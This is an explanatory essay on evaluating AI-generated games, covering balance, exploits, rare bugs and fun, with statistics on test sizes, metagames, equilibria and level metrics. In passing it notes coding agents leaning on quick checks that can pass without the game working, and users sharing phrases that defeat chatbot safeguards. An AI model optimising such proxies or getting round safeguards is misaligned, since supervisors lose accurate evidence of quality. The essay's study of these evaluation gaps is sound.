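# Evaluating AI-generated games and other artifacts whose quality appears only in mass use

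## Why some qualities of a game show only in play

A generated game is a finished, playable game made by an AI system or another algorithm, and evaluating it means deciding whether it is good. Researchers first faced this problem in procedural content generation (PCG), the making of game content such as levels, maps or rules by algorithm. The problem has become more pressing now that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own, can build whole games from a written description. The generator is whatever makes the game, such as a short algorithm, a language model or an agent. A reviewer can test most software against its specification, but a game can meet its specification in full and still be unfair, tedious, or open to a trick that nobody foresaw.

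Suppose a coding agent writes a small online card game for two players, with sixty cards. The program deals, keeps score correctly, declares a winner and passes all its automated tests. One easily played card lets its owner draw two more cards whenever one of their creatures dies. This card may be a pleasant bonus, or it may end up in every deck within a month, so that each match depends on who draws it first. Reading the code cannot show which will happen, because the code does exactly what the card's text describes. Skullclamp, a card with much the same effect, caused a similar problem in Magic: The Gathering, and the publisher banned it in 2004. A few days later, as the retailer Card Kingdom recounts on its blog, the developer Aaron Forsythe asked in print how "such a ridiculous card" had got through the company's development process.

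Getting a program to run is no longer the hard part. In March 2026 a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild simplified text versions of two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. The runs cost about $20 and $6 respectively. After about two hours with each game, the researcher judged both mostly playable, with many missing or broken features. A closer look at the Slay the Spire version in July found further problems, most of which take time, close examination or an experienced player to notice. This was a fairly easy test, because the designers of the original games had already balanced them. By October the programmer Simon Willison was using a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, to make new games without looking at the code. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes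 four that he had "genuinely enjoyed playing". He was judging games he had commissioned himself, and his verdict doesn't show what would happen if a thousand strangers played them.

### What it takes to see each quality

A playtest is a session in which people or programs play an unfinished game to help its makers learn about it. How much the makers can learn depends heavily on which quality of the game they are evaluating.

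A single session of play shows whether a game's controls work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, compared two AI systems that build browser games and revise them over several rounds. One built, ran and inspected its games without playing them. The other added an AI playtester that looked at the screen and used mouse and keyboard as a person would. The first system's games met an average of 52.2% of the criteria that human experts had written for each game, and the second system's games met 66.8%. The second system also had a memory that carried lessons from task to task, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to playtesting, but playing the games did expose obvious faults, such as buttons that did nothing and victory conditions that never triggered.

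One session can also hint at difficulty. The researcher Christoph Salge gave Claude Opus 5.5 an old three-page concept, and in 17 minutes it returned a game with every feature he had asked for. In *Escape from Earth*, Salge (2026) reports that he watched a friend play it and concluded that it was a bit too easy. But that session shows only how hard the game is for that friend. Difficulty varies with the player's skill, so measuring it takes many sessions with different players.

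Rare bugs also show only in play. David Kerr sells Double Skunk, a cribbage game whose code AI wrote under his direction. In AIM Discovers' *David Kerr on teaching cribbage and directing AI in Double Skunk* (2026), he explains that one mode was meant to run for a fixed number of hands, but the code had kept the ordinary rule ending a game at 121 points. From about the ninth hand on, every hand stopped before the game had counted it. Kerr found the fault by playing, and a tester who stopped after eight hands would probably have missed it. Other bugs need a particular combination of cards. The Witchwood, a 2018 expansion for Blizzard's online card game Hearthstone, had 135 cards, which make 9,045 pairs and 400,995 sets of three, not counting combinations with cards already in circulation. Programs can do much of this testing because no session depends on what another player has learned. Hearthstone's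 then director, Ben Brode, says in PC Gamer's *Hearthstone's Ben Brode* that automated tests typically play every card a hundred thousand times to look for faults. Testers can calculate how rare a fault a given number of sessions can catch.

Balance is another kind of property. It is the degree to which a game's options or sides give players comparable chances, so that no option dominates, and it depends on what everybody else is playing. The mix of strategies that a population uses at a given time is the metagame. If $p_j$ is the share of players using deck $j$, and $m_{ij}$ is the chance that deck $i$ beats deck $j$, then the win rate of deck $i$ is

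$$w_i = \sum_j p_j\, m_{ij}.$$

Suppose a fast deck beats a combination deck 70% of the time, loses to a defensive deck 70% of the time and splits games against itself. In a population that is 60% combination, 20% fast and 20% defensive, the fast deck wins 58% of its games. Once players notice and 60% of them are using the defensive deck, with 20% on each of the others, it wins 42%, even though no card has changed. A million sessions drawn from the first population would measure the 58% win rate very precisely but would not show that it would fall when players switched decks.

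Dean Ayala, a Hearthstone designer, describes this cycle in GamesIndustry.biz's *Balancing Hearthstone*. In a healthy metagame, players respond to a powerful deck with decks that beat it, and its win rate falls. The team steps in when the cycle stops because nothing beats the top deck. In the formula's terms, a deck with better than even odds against every rival stays above 50% whatever the mix, until somebody invents a deck that beats it. Judging balance therefore requires knowing about decks that do not exist yet, and a whole player base can take months to find them. Brode recalls that players discovered the best deck of one Hearthstone season only two weeks before the next set of cards replaced it. He also describes a deck that mostly lost for players with fewer than 50 games of practice but mostly won for those with more, so short tests with newcomers would have made it look weak. These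 are designers' recollections from interviews, and neither man published the underlying data, but both had access to the game's records and no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly experts predict.

Most exploits are discovered in the same way. An exploit is a way of playing that the rules or code permit but the designer did not intend, and that gives an undue advantage. For example, METR's rebuilt Slay the Spire let a player remove two cards from their deck in one visit to a shop, where the original allows one. A trick that one in ten thousand players finds stays rare if they play alone and never talk, but it can become standard practice within days if they post their discoveries. Isolated tests therefore tend to underestimate how common an exploit will be after release.

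Finding out whether a game is fun requires people to play it, and fun can diverge from all the qualities discussed above. Brode's team weakened a Hearthstone deck that ranked about seventeenth and probably lost more games than it won, because players so disliked losing to it. Conversely, Ayala says a 65% win rate does not matter "if everyone's having a good time". *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared code correctness with players' preferences in 3D browser games that four coding agents built from the same written specifications. Automated tests checked each game's code against its specification. People also played pairs of games without knowing which agent had made them and voted for the better one, and a statistical model turned the votes into each agent's expected win rate against an average opponent. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on the code tests,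 at 59.8 and 59.4 out of 100, but their expected win rates with players were 25.9% and 69.2%. The study covered only four agents, and each model ran in its own maker's software, so it cannot isolate why the two agents' results with players differed. It does show that the code score cannot substitute for finding out what players like.

Even those votes show only which of two games a person preferred after trying both. Lasting fun takes time to observe. The usual behavioural measure is retention, the share of new players who return after a set number of days, so measuring thirty-day retention takes at least thirty days.

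### Three sources for a score

Researchers in procedural content generation (PCG) needed to score games automatically long before coding agents arrived. In search-based PCG, a program makes a batch of candidate levels or rule sets, gives each a numerical score, discards the worst, makes altered copies of the best and repeats. The results depend on the evaluation function, the rule that assigns the score. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) sorts these functions into three classes that still cover the field.

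A direct evaluation function computes a score from the artifact's own properties, such as the number of paths to a maze's exit or a weapon's rate of fire, without anyone playing. The designer may base the formula on a theory of what players enjoy or fit it to data. One group that the survey covers asked players of a Super Mario clone how various levels had made them feel, then trained neural networks to predict fun, frustration and four other states from a level's parameters and the player's style. Such a score reflects human judgment only indirectly, and its reliability depends on how closely the new level resembles the ones people played.

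A simulation-based function has a program play the game and scores what happens. Hom and Marks searched a space of 5,616 board games resembling Tic-Tac-Toe, Reversi and Checkers by having a game engine play both sides, and gave the highest scores to games in which neither side came out ahead. Their playing program stayed the same, but in other designs it learns. Togelius and Schmidhuber gave low scores to rule sets that were trivial or impossible for their learning program, and high scores to those it could master after some time. A learning program resembles a player population more closely than a fixed one does, but a single learner is still very different from thousands of people sharing what they find.

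Interactive functions score content by asking human players about it or by recording what they do, such as how long they use it or when they quit. Togelius and colleagues noted that questions interrupt play, while behavioural data are often noisy, inaccurate or delayed.

A model judge, an AI model that scores an artifact, can be classified the same way. It counts as a direct function if it reads code or screenshots and as a simulation if it plays the game.

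All three classes usually deliver a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about. Togelius and colleagues called the design of an evaluation function "ill-posed" because the designer must first decide what to optimise and then how to formalise it. They expected any formula for fun to rest on conflicting assumptions. In the board-game example, a coin toss would score perfectly for balance because it favours neither side, but that would not make it a good game. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development*, define a playful game as one with reliable functions, appealing visuals and rich gameplay, and have agents test and revise games with those aims. Their method raised scores on a benchmark called GameCraft-Bench from 50.81 to 60.05. According to Bai and colleagues, however, that benchmark replays recorded inputs and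 has a vision model grade the result, so the gain reflects the model's grades, which players may or may not agree with.

### The supervisor's problem

A generator's supervisor is anyone who must accept or reject its work, such as a studio deciding whether to publish a game, a platform deciding what to host, or a company training the generator. Supervisors need to judge a game before release or during training, but they can judge it best after release, once a large population has adapted to it. By then, players have already experienced any flaws.

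Hearthstone's testers can play only a small fraction of what the public plays after launch. Blizzard made each expansion in 28 weeks, and for the last 14 a team of world-class players did little but tune it. The outcome still differed from their expectations every time, Ayala told GamesIndustry.biz, because in the first 30 seconds after launch the public plays "100 times more than we did in 14 weeks". That ratio is more a designer's figure of speech than a count, but even if it were much smaller, the public would play more than the team had within an hour. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Magic, goes further by maintaining a small group of players who adapt to one another before release. It describes an internal league whose members build and refine competitive decks about a year ahead of the public. An earlier version ran six months ahead, which left too little time to act on the results.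 The whole process, from first ideas to final card text, takes about two and a half years.

By comparison, Salge's first version took 17 minutes to make, and the median build in Bai and colleagues' study took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent. Careful human evaluation was slow even when making a game took longer, and it is now the bottleneck by a wide margin.

Waiting until release to judge a game's quality has drawbacks. A developer can then use telemetry, the records of players' actions that a game logs automatically, and run A/B tests, which assign live users at random to different versions and compare the outcomes. But by then players have put hours, and often money, into whatever turns out to be broken. Repairs also change how people play. Ayala's team changes published cards sparingly, partly because players who expect a fix wait for it instead of looking for counter-strategies.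 Some developers now let the generator run the whole cycle, using tools that let an agent publish a game, study its player data and republish it, as Smith (2026) reports in *Playgama launches a suite of tools*.

Training makes the problem worse. A generator that learns from scores may need them for thousands of games, and nobody can wait a season for each, so the scores will come from measures that are quick to compute. The agents in Bai and colleagues' study were not in training, but their working habits suggest where relying on quick checks leads. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on type checks and isolated unit tests, which can pass without drawing a frame of the game. GPT-6 Astra spent nearly 90% on full builds and checks in a running browser. Players found a difference between the two agents' games that the code tests did not detect.

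Other products also have qualities that appear only in use. An engineer can inspect a social platform's ranking rule but can't see what people will post once they have learned what it rewards. A market's rules may look fair until traders find a way to collude within them. A chatbot's flattery can please a user in one conversation but do harm over a year, and users share phrases that defeat its safeguards much as players share exploits. Games are the easiest of these products to study because their rules are explicit, their outcomes are usually well defined, and the software can log every move. A researcher can also replay a match a hundred thousand times for very little money. Designers talk freely about their failures too, perhaps because those failures rarely do serious harm.

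## What a test of limited size can reveal

A hundred thousand replays of a match sound like a thorough test, but their value depends on what the testers hope to find. The simplest case is a fault that strikes at random, such as a crash when two particular cards meet. Suppose it appears in a fraction $p$ of sessions, and that sessions are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on any other. One session misses the fault with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ sessions of a test miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

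$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a fault appears in 1 of 50,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has a 2% chance of showing it. If $p$ is the chance that the fault appears in any one session, the chance that $n$ sessions all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing the fault requires this to fall to 0.05, which takes about $3/p$ sessions, or 150,000 here. If people play 100,000 sessions a day after release, the fault will appear about twice a day.

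Reversing the same relation gives the rule of three. If a fault does not appear in $n$ sessions, then with 95% confidence its frequency is below $3/n$. A thousand clean sessions rule out a fault more common than about 1 in 333, but give little evidence about rarer ones. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. The paper also notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than its real one. The limit depends only on the size of the trial, so a small trial gives a high limit even for a harmless drug.

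The count of test sessions also applies to only one version of a game. If a coding agent revises its game every night and runs 1,000 automated sessions before each release, it will have run 150,000 sessions after five months, but only 1,000 on each version. Sessions on older versions still count as evidence about faults that the revisions could not have affected, but those faults are hard to identify when the agent rewrites code freely.

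### Estimating what nobody has seen

A game can have many rare faults at once. Suppose it has 200, each appearing in 1 of 50,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions will find about four of them, probably once each. Fixing those four barely improves the game, because 196 remain, but testers can use them to estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new fault. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for species they have not yet caught, divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the number of sessions. Here that gives 4/1,000, or 0.4%, close to the true chance of 196/50,000, or 0.39%.

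Böhme brought this idea to software testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to break it. It treats each distinct path through the code as a species. In one 24-hour run, the fuzzer caused no crash but found its most recent new path only seconds before the end. The chance that the next input opens a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability, so a tester can quantify the remaining risk without having seen a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds a way to extrapolate how far that risk would fall with more tests, which helps testers decide when to stop. A game tester could count card combinations or reachable positions in the same way. But the estimate only covers more sessions of the same kind, so a million games by one simulated player are weak evidence about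 paths that only people would take.

Testers can also learn from near misses. Developers of language models face a similar gap in scale, because they test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then serve billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when the answer it actually produced was harmless. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ queries is

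$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the earlier formula with unequal probabilities. Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with the highest $p_i$. The researchers transformed the probabilities to a scale on which extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line, fitted the line to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, but a plain count of failures in the small test would often have been zero.

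*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of 7,725 queries, based on the other 30%. But the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so a random split puts versions of the same query on both sides, and the held-out queries were not very new. A game tester could use the same technique by restoring a saved position many times and recording how often play from it ends in a broken state. However, the forecasts depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to attackers who, unlike players of a competitive game, do not adapt.

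### How many games a win rate takes

To judge balance, a tester has to measure how often a deck or character wins. For a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error after $n$ independent games is about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Setting the margin to 2 percentage points gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400.$$

A hundred games take two human testers a long week and leave a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many games, so a margin of 1 point requires about 9,600.

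Players routinely draw stronger conclusions than their results support. *Magic Math* (Karsten, 2018), an article on the Magic website ChannelFireball, opens with two people who play ten games of a Magic matchup, see one deck win seven, and conclude that its win rate is 70%. The 95% interval for seven wins in ten runs from about 40% to 89%, so the winning deck may well be the worse one. The article also considers two decks whose win rates differ by 3.8 percentage points over a total of 1,200 games. If the decks were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Karsten concludes that players cannot choose the last few cards of a deck from playtest results alone. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real 3.8-point gap requires about 2,700 games with each deck.

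The totals grow quickly in games with many options. A hundred characters make 4,950 pairings, and 2,400 games for each come to about 12 million. At twenty minutes a game, that is a year of full-time work for 2,000 people if each game has one human player, or 4,000 if it has two. Even then, about one estimate in twenty, or roughly 250 pairings, would be off by more than 2 percentage points. A designer who adjusts the pairings that look most lopsided will therefore be responding partly to sampling error.

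### The same rules with different win rates

Twelve million games would still measure only how often each strategy beats each of the others. An overall win rate, such as the one given earlier for the fast deck, also depends on how many players choose each strategy, so even a symmetric game can look unbalanced. Suppose a game has three strategies. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and a strategy that meets itself wins half its games. If half the players choose A, a quarter choose B and a quarter choose C, and opponents are matched at random, then C wins 52.5% of its games, A wins 50% and B wins 47.5%.

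| Strategy | Share of players | Against A | Against B | Against C | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 47.5% |
| C | 25% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52.5% |

C looks too strong and B too weak, but only because so many players chose A.

Acting on these win rates can do harm. Suppose the designer weakens C so that it beats A only 55% of the time. C's overall win rate in the present population falls to 50%, which looks like a success. But once players have adjusted, the mix in which all three strategies do equally well is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, instead of the third each it would have been without the change. The change therefore makes C more common and reduces the share of B, which already had the lowest win rate. B's share falls because, although it beats C, it loses to A, and A now loses to C less often.

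The example also shows why evaluators need to define "balanced" before measuring it. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) lists three candidate definitions: every matchup is close to 50%, every deck is close to 50% against the current population, or every deck is equally popular. The original three-strategy game always fails the first and meets the other two only when players divide evenly, yet many designers would be happy with it. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method in which the designer draws a graph of which strategies should beat which, and by how much, and a simulation-based search looks for the game settings that come closest to it. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) argues that an imbalanced metagame encourages players to invent new decks if several kinds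 are still viable. A deck that beats only the most popular rival is easy to build, but it does poorly against a varied field.

### Equilibrium analysis

One remedy is to calculate the mix of strategies at which no player could gain by switching, called a Nash equilibrium, instead of measuring how strategies perform against today's players. The regret of a mix is the most a player could gain by switching. In the table above, an average player wins 50% of games and would win 52.5% by switching to C, the best choice, so the regret is 2.5 percentage points. If each strategy made up a third of the mix, the regret would be zero.

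Real games have too many strategies for anyone to write down the full table of payoffs. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method that estimates payoffs by simulation. The analyst picks a manageable set of strategies, has programs play them against one another, and records the average results in a table. The analyst then computes an equilibrium of that table, looks for a new strategy that would do well against it, adds that strategy to the set, and repeats the process. Wellman and colleagues list three ways the table can differ from the real game: the simulator may be inaccurate, the table covers only some of the available strategies, and the payoffs come from a limited number of noisy runs.

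Of these, sampling noise is the one statistics handles best. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table no player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching. The factor of two arises because the estimate may be too high for the strategy a player uses and too low for the alternative. In one of the paper's examples, three versions of the Go program AlphaGo had played 63, 65 and 133 games in their three pairings. This supports $\epsilon = 0.15$ with 78% confidence, so a player might still gain as much as 30 points of win rate by switching, which is far too loose a bound for balancing a game. In another example, a small poker game with outcomes from −13 to 13, guaranteeing $\epsilon = 0.05$ with 95% confidence would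 take 886,000 samples for each combination of strategies, but only 100 were available. By the same calculation, getting every win rate for the hundred characters above within 2 points at once would take about 15,000 games per pairing, or 75 million in all.

These are worst-case guarantees, so the estimates may be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. Even rough tables can show patterns that a ranking leaves out. Tuyls and colleagues found that one early version of AlphaGo beat a second, the second beat an older program called Zen, and Zen beat the first. Elo ratings, which give each player a single number for strength, cannot represent such a cycle.

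A small $\epsilon$ does not fully determine the outcome, because a game can have several equilibria. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) shows that the worst equilibrium of an estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse for its players than the worst equilibrium of the true game. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, every equilibrium gives players in equal positions an even chance of winning, so the discrepancy matters mainly in games where players can trade or cooperate.

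A missing strategy is a more serious problem. Suppose someone invents a strategy D that beats each of A, B and C 55% of the time. In the new equilibrium, everyone plays D. No number of games among A, B and C would have revealed this, and the analyst's confidence interval would have kept narrowing around a mix that nobody will play. The step that looks for new strategies is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on how good the search is.

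Real players may also be far from an equilibrium. Tuyls and colleagues studied Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide 100 troops among five places and whoever has more troops in more places wins. Data from people playing it on Facebook included three popular strategies that formed a cycle. Of the players who used one of these three, 60% put 20 troops in each place. Against that mix of players, the even split scores only 45% in the researchers' payoff table, while a rival strategy used by 25% of them scores 74%. At equilibrium, the even split would be the least common of the three, at about 29%. The data do not show whether players later moved towards the better choice. An equilibrium is therefore useful to a supervisor mostly as a stress test. It shows which options would survive determined competition, though casual players may never compete that hard.

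### Players who search and copy

The formulas for detection and precision treat sessions as independent draws. That is reasonable for a random crash but not for an exploit, because players look for exploits on purpose and tell each other about them.

Magic's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, has repeatedly acted on the belief that shared information helps players solve formats faster. In 2012 it cut the number of winning deck lists it posted from Magic Online, the digital version of the game. *WotC stops posting most MTGO decklists* (Lee, 2012) reports that the company's developers felt posting every list led players to solve formats "far too efficiently". Three years later the company asked the website MTGGoldfish to stop publishing the win rates of decks against each other. Rich Stein criticised that request in Hipsters of the Coast (2015) but agreed that players copy decks. He described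 a weekly column presenting a cheap deck whose cards doubled in price within a few days.

Wizards tried again in February 2026, when it limited the lists from smaller events to the top 8 or top 16 players (MTG Salvation, *Magic Online Reverses Controversial Decision To Limit Decklist Information*, 2026). According to Cards Realm's *MTGO Data Update is an Attack on Competitive Magic*, a member of the Magic Online team said the aim was to leave players a puzzle to solve by playing. Wizards of the Coast's *Reversing Decklist Display Changes* (2026) gives a different motive, that online results were over-represented in public statistics. Wizards dropped the change within the week after protests. This shows that a company with access to the records thought public lists made a metagame settle enough faster to justify annoying its most devoted customers, though it doesn't measure how much faster.

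A simple model shows how much copying could matter. Let $x$ be the share of players who use an exploit, $a$ the rate per day at which a player finds it alone, and $b$ the number of other players to whom each user passes it per day while it is still rare. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a + b x)(1 - x).$$

The spread of an exploit can be modeled as $dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 - F)$, where $F$ is the share of players who know it, $a$ is the daily rate at which a player discovers it alone, and $b$ sets how fast players copy it from others. The first factor is the rate at which a player who lacks the exploit learns it, and the second is the share who still lack it. Marketing researchers use the same equation for the spread of new products. If 100,000 players each play one session a day, and each session has a 1 in 50,000 chance of uncovering the exploit, then $a = 0.00002$. If nobody copies, about 60 players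 know the exploit after a month, and half of them know it after 95 years. If $b = 1$, 2% of players know it after one week and 96% after two. If $b = 2$, half know it within six days. Before release, 1,000 independent test sessions would have had a 2% chance of finding it.

The model's most useful result is how little rarity delays an exploit's spread. When $b$ is much larger than $a$, the time until half the players use the exploit is about $\ln(b/a)/b$. An exploit ten times harder to find therefore gives the developer only 2.3 more days at $b = 1$, plus a few days' wait for somebody to find it first. By contrast, a random crash that is ten times rarer affects a tenth as many sessions. A supervisor applying the rule of three might reasonably accept a fault that is too rare to matter, but low frequency in testing offers very little protection against exploits that players want to use and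 can describe in a sentence.

The values of $b$ here are illustrative. Among other simplifications, the model assumes that everyone who hears of the exploit uses it, that all players mix evenly, and that the developer does nothing. An exploit that takes great skill would spread more slowly and stop before every player used it. A popular video could reach most players in a day, faster than person-to-person copying. In a game that people play alone and never discuss, $b$ is close to zero and the independent-session formulas work well.

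### Does skilled searching change the arithmetic?

Professional testers do not play at random. A good one reads the sixty cards from the earlier example, notices the one that draws extra cards, and builds a deck around it on the first afternoon. If a targeted session is $k$ times as likely as an ordinary one to expose a rare fault, $n$ targeted sessions are about as likely to catch it as $kn$ ordinary ones. With $k = 150$, a test of 1,000 sessions has a 95% chance of catching the 1-in-50,000 fault. Publishers hire testers who can search this way. In Card Kingdom's *Making Magic with Melissa DeTora*, DeTora, who played her first Magic tournament in 1999 and joined Wizards in 2015, describes working with some of the game's best former players. Programs can also search deliberately, by steering towards situations they have not yet tried.

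The objection is right that raw session counts badly understate the value of a good test. But $k$ varies from fault to fault. It may be in the thousands for a card that looks suspicious to an expert and below one for a trick that experts would dismiss as silly, and nobody knows it in advance for a fault that nobody has imagined. A targeted search proves that an exploit exists by finding it. If the search finds nothing, the result doesn't support a bound like $3/n$, because the sessions were not a random sample of play. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) similarly argues that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerability, it is unclear what to conclude about how many remain. This is more pessimistic than Böhme's position. Böhme's estimate still helps in judging whether the same fuzzer would find more if it kept running, but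 a different attacker might find vulnerabilities that this fuzzer never would.

The public also includes skilled searchers. If one in a hundred of 100,000 players searches as well as a professional and plays ten games on launch day, those players complete 10,000 expert games that day. A team of ten professionals at the same pace would need 100 working days. For example, Zen of Design's *Life After Ship* (2013) recalls that the designers of Magic's first release knew the game had potential, but their limited playtesting fell far short of finding all the convoluted strategies that players would find.

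Testers can try to measure how complete their search is. One way is to plant known exploits in a copy of the game and count how many the team finds. Another is to borrow a method from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. If one team finds 20 exploits, a second finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$, of which the teams have found 25. The calculation requires the two searches to be independent, and the 2023 paper on vulnerabilities rejects the method for fuzzing partly for that reason. Human teams have the same problem in a milder form. Both will find the obvious exploits, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so a supervisor should treat the five remaining exploits as a minimum. Two teams with different habits, such as tournament players and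 a search program, would give a better estimate than two groups of former professionals.

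## Computed measures of generated levels, checked against players' ratings

Most computed measures are direct evaluation functions, which score a level from its data alone, without any play. Scoring ten thousand levels takes very little computation, so sampling error nearly disappears. Few studies have checked whether the scores track anything that players notice or enjoy, and their results are mixed.

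### Expressive range analysis

The best-known way to use such measures is expressive range analysis, which Smith and Whitehead introduced in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010). At the time, researchers usually presented a generator by printing a few of its levels or reporting how quickly it made them. But a fast generator is useless if its levels are nearly identical. Smith and Whitehead wanted to show the full range of levels that a generator tends to make.

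The analyst first chooses two measures that apply to any level. Each should describe the level as a whole, and neither should repeat one of the generator's settings, because the plot would then only show what the designer had chosen. The analyst then runs the generator thousands of times, scores every level on both measures, and plots the levels with one measure on each axis. Dividing the plot into small cells and colouring the cells with more levels more brightly turns it into a density map, which shows the kinds of level that the generator makes often and those it rarely or never makes. The analyst can then change a setting, repeat the process and compare the two maps.

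Smith and Whitehead applied this to Launchpad, their own generator of running-and-jumping levels, with 10,000 levels in most plots. The map was heavily skewed towards levels whose platforms follow a straight line. They attributed this to a small change late in development. Early levels had lacked recognisable patterns, so they had made the generator slightly more likely to repeat any component it had just used. Repeated upward jumps then joined into long, straight slopes. Smith and Whitehead wrote that they would never have noticed this side effect without the analysis.

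### Linearity and leniency in a small level

Launchpad's two measures, linearity and leniency, became common choices for platform games. Linearity describes how closely a level follows a straight line. If the centre of platform $i$ is at horizontal position $x_i$ and height $y_i$, the analyst fits the least-squares line $a + bx$ through the centres and computes the average vertical distance from it:

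$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,y_i-(a+bx_i)\right|.$$

Suppose a level has five platforms, with centres at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tiles from the start and at heights of 2, 3, 2, 5 and 3 tiles. The best-fitting line is $1.8 + 0.04x$, which passes through heights of 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8. The platforms are 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 0.8 tiles away from it, so the mean distance is $D = 0.8$.

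Leniency describes how forgiving a level is. Each object $o$ has a weight $w(o)$, and the analyst adds up the weights and subtracts the average gap width $\bar{g}$:

$$\text{leniency} = \sum_{o} w(o) - \bar{g}.$$

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015) took their leniency weights from earlier work: 1 for a power-up, −0.5 for a gap, a cannon or a flower tube, and −1 for an enemy. If the small level has one power-up, three enemies and two gaps, 2 and 4 tiles wide, its weights add up to $1 - 3 - 1 = -3$. Subtracting the average gap width of 3 gives a leniency of −6.

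Researchers usually rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the levels in their study. If leniency in a study ranges from −10 to 2, the small level scores 0.33. The rescaled score depends on which other levels are in the study, so readers cannot compare scores between papers. The direction of the leniency scale also varies. Smith and Whitehead gave higher scores to harsher levels, while Mariño and colleagues gave them to gentler ones.

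Leniency doesn't account for where enemies are. The level would score −6 whether all three enemies stood exactly where the player lands after the wider gap or on a ledge that the player never needs to visit. Smith and Whitehead chose their original weights by intuition and hesitated to call the result a measure of difficulty, but later papers often treated it as one.

### Variety that players cannot see

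A wide spread on a density map means that a generator's levels differ on the two chosen measures, but players may not notice the differences. The game developer Kate Compton called this the problem of the thousand bowls of oatmeal. *Not All the Same* (Berns, Volz and colleagues, 2024) quotes her description of artefacts that are "technically distinct to the computer, but perceived by humans as uniform". Its example is the space game No Man's Sky, whose 18 quintillion possible planets are all mathematically unique, though many look much the same.

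Berns and colleagues tested how well computed measures match people's sense of similarity between game levels. They showed 456 people levels from Candy Crush Saga and The Legend of Zelda, either as screenshots or as grids of coloured tiles, and asked which of two levels looked more like a third. From 11,400 answers in each of four conditions, they built maps that place levels close together if people found them similar, and compared these with the output of 12 computed measures. DreamSim and CLIP, two neural networks that can compare images, came closest. DreamSim had an advantage because its developers had trained it on human judgements of similarity. Among the measures designed by game researchers, the best compared only how often each type of tile appeared, not where the tiles were. Measures of symmetry did poorly and often agreed with people less than would be expected by chance.

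The participants looked at these levels without playing them. Moving one platform can make a jump impossible while hardly changing the picture, so what makes levels similar to play could be quite different from what makes them look similar. A generator can also produce varied levels that look convincing in pictures but that nobody can finish. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) compared ways of generating levels for Lode Runner, a game of ladders and digging. One was wave function collapse, an algorithm that fills a grid so that neighbouring tiles match patterns from example levels. All its levels were unplayable, while most of those from the researchers' own method were playable. The researchers showed pictures of the levels to 18 people, who did not have to play them. Their answers about playability did not favour the playable levels, as the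 researchers had expected they would.

### Choosing what to measure

A generator may look varied on one pair of measures and monotonous on another, so the choice of measures largely determines the result. *Expanding Horizons of Level Diversity via Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning* (2025) notes that no measure of diversity is universally accepted and that the existing ones can conflict. *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (2024), a review, describes a case where two standard ways of comparing images gave contrasting results for the same generators.

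Some papers name a formula after the experience it is meant to represent. *Word2Minecraft* (2025), which uses language models to build Minecraft levels, calculates "map enjoyment" from the share of tiles that players cannot walk on. Its "objective enjoyment" is the average length of the shortest path from the start to each goal. An evolutionary algorithm beat both language models on these measures, which the researchers had expected because the algorithm optimised only path length. The result shows that the algorithm produces long paths, but it does not show whether players enjoy them.

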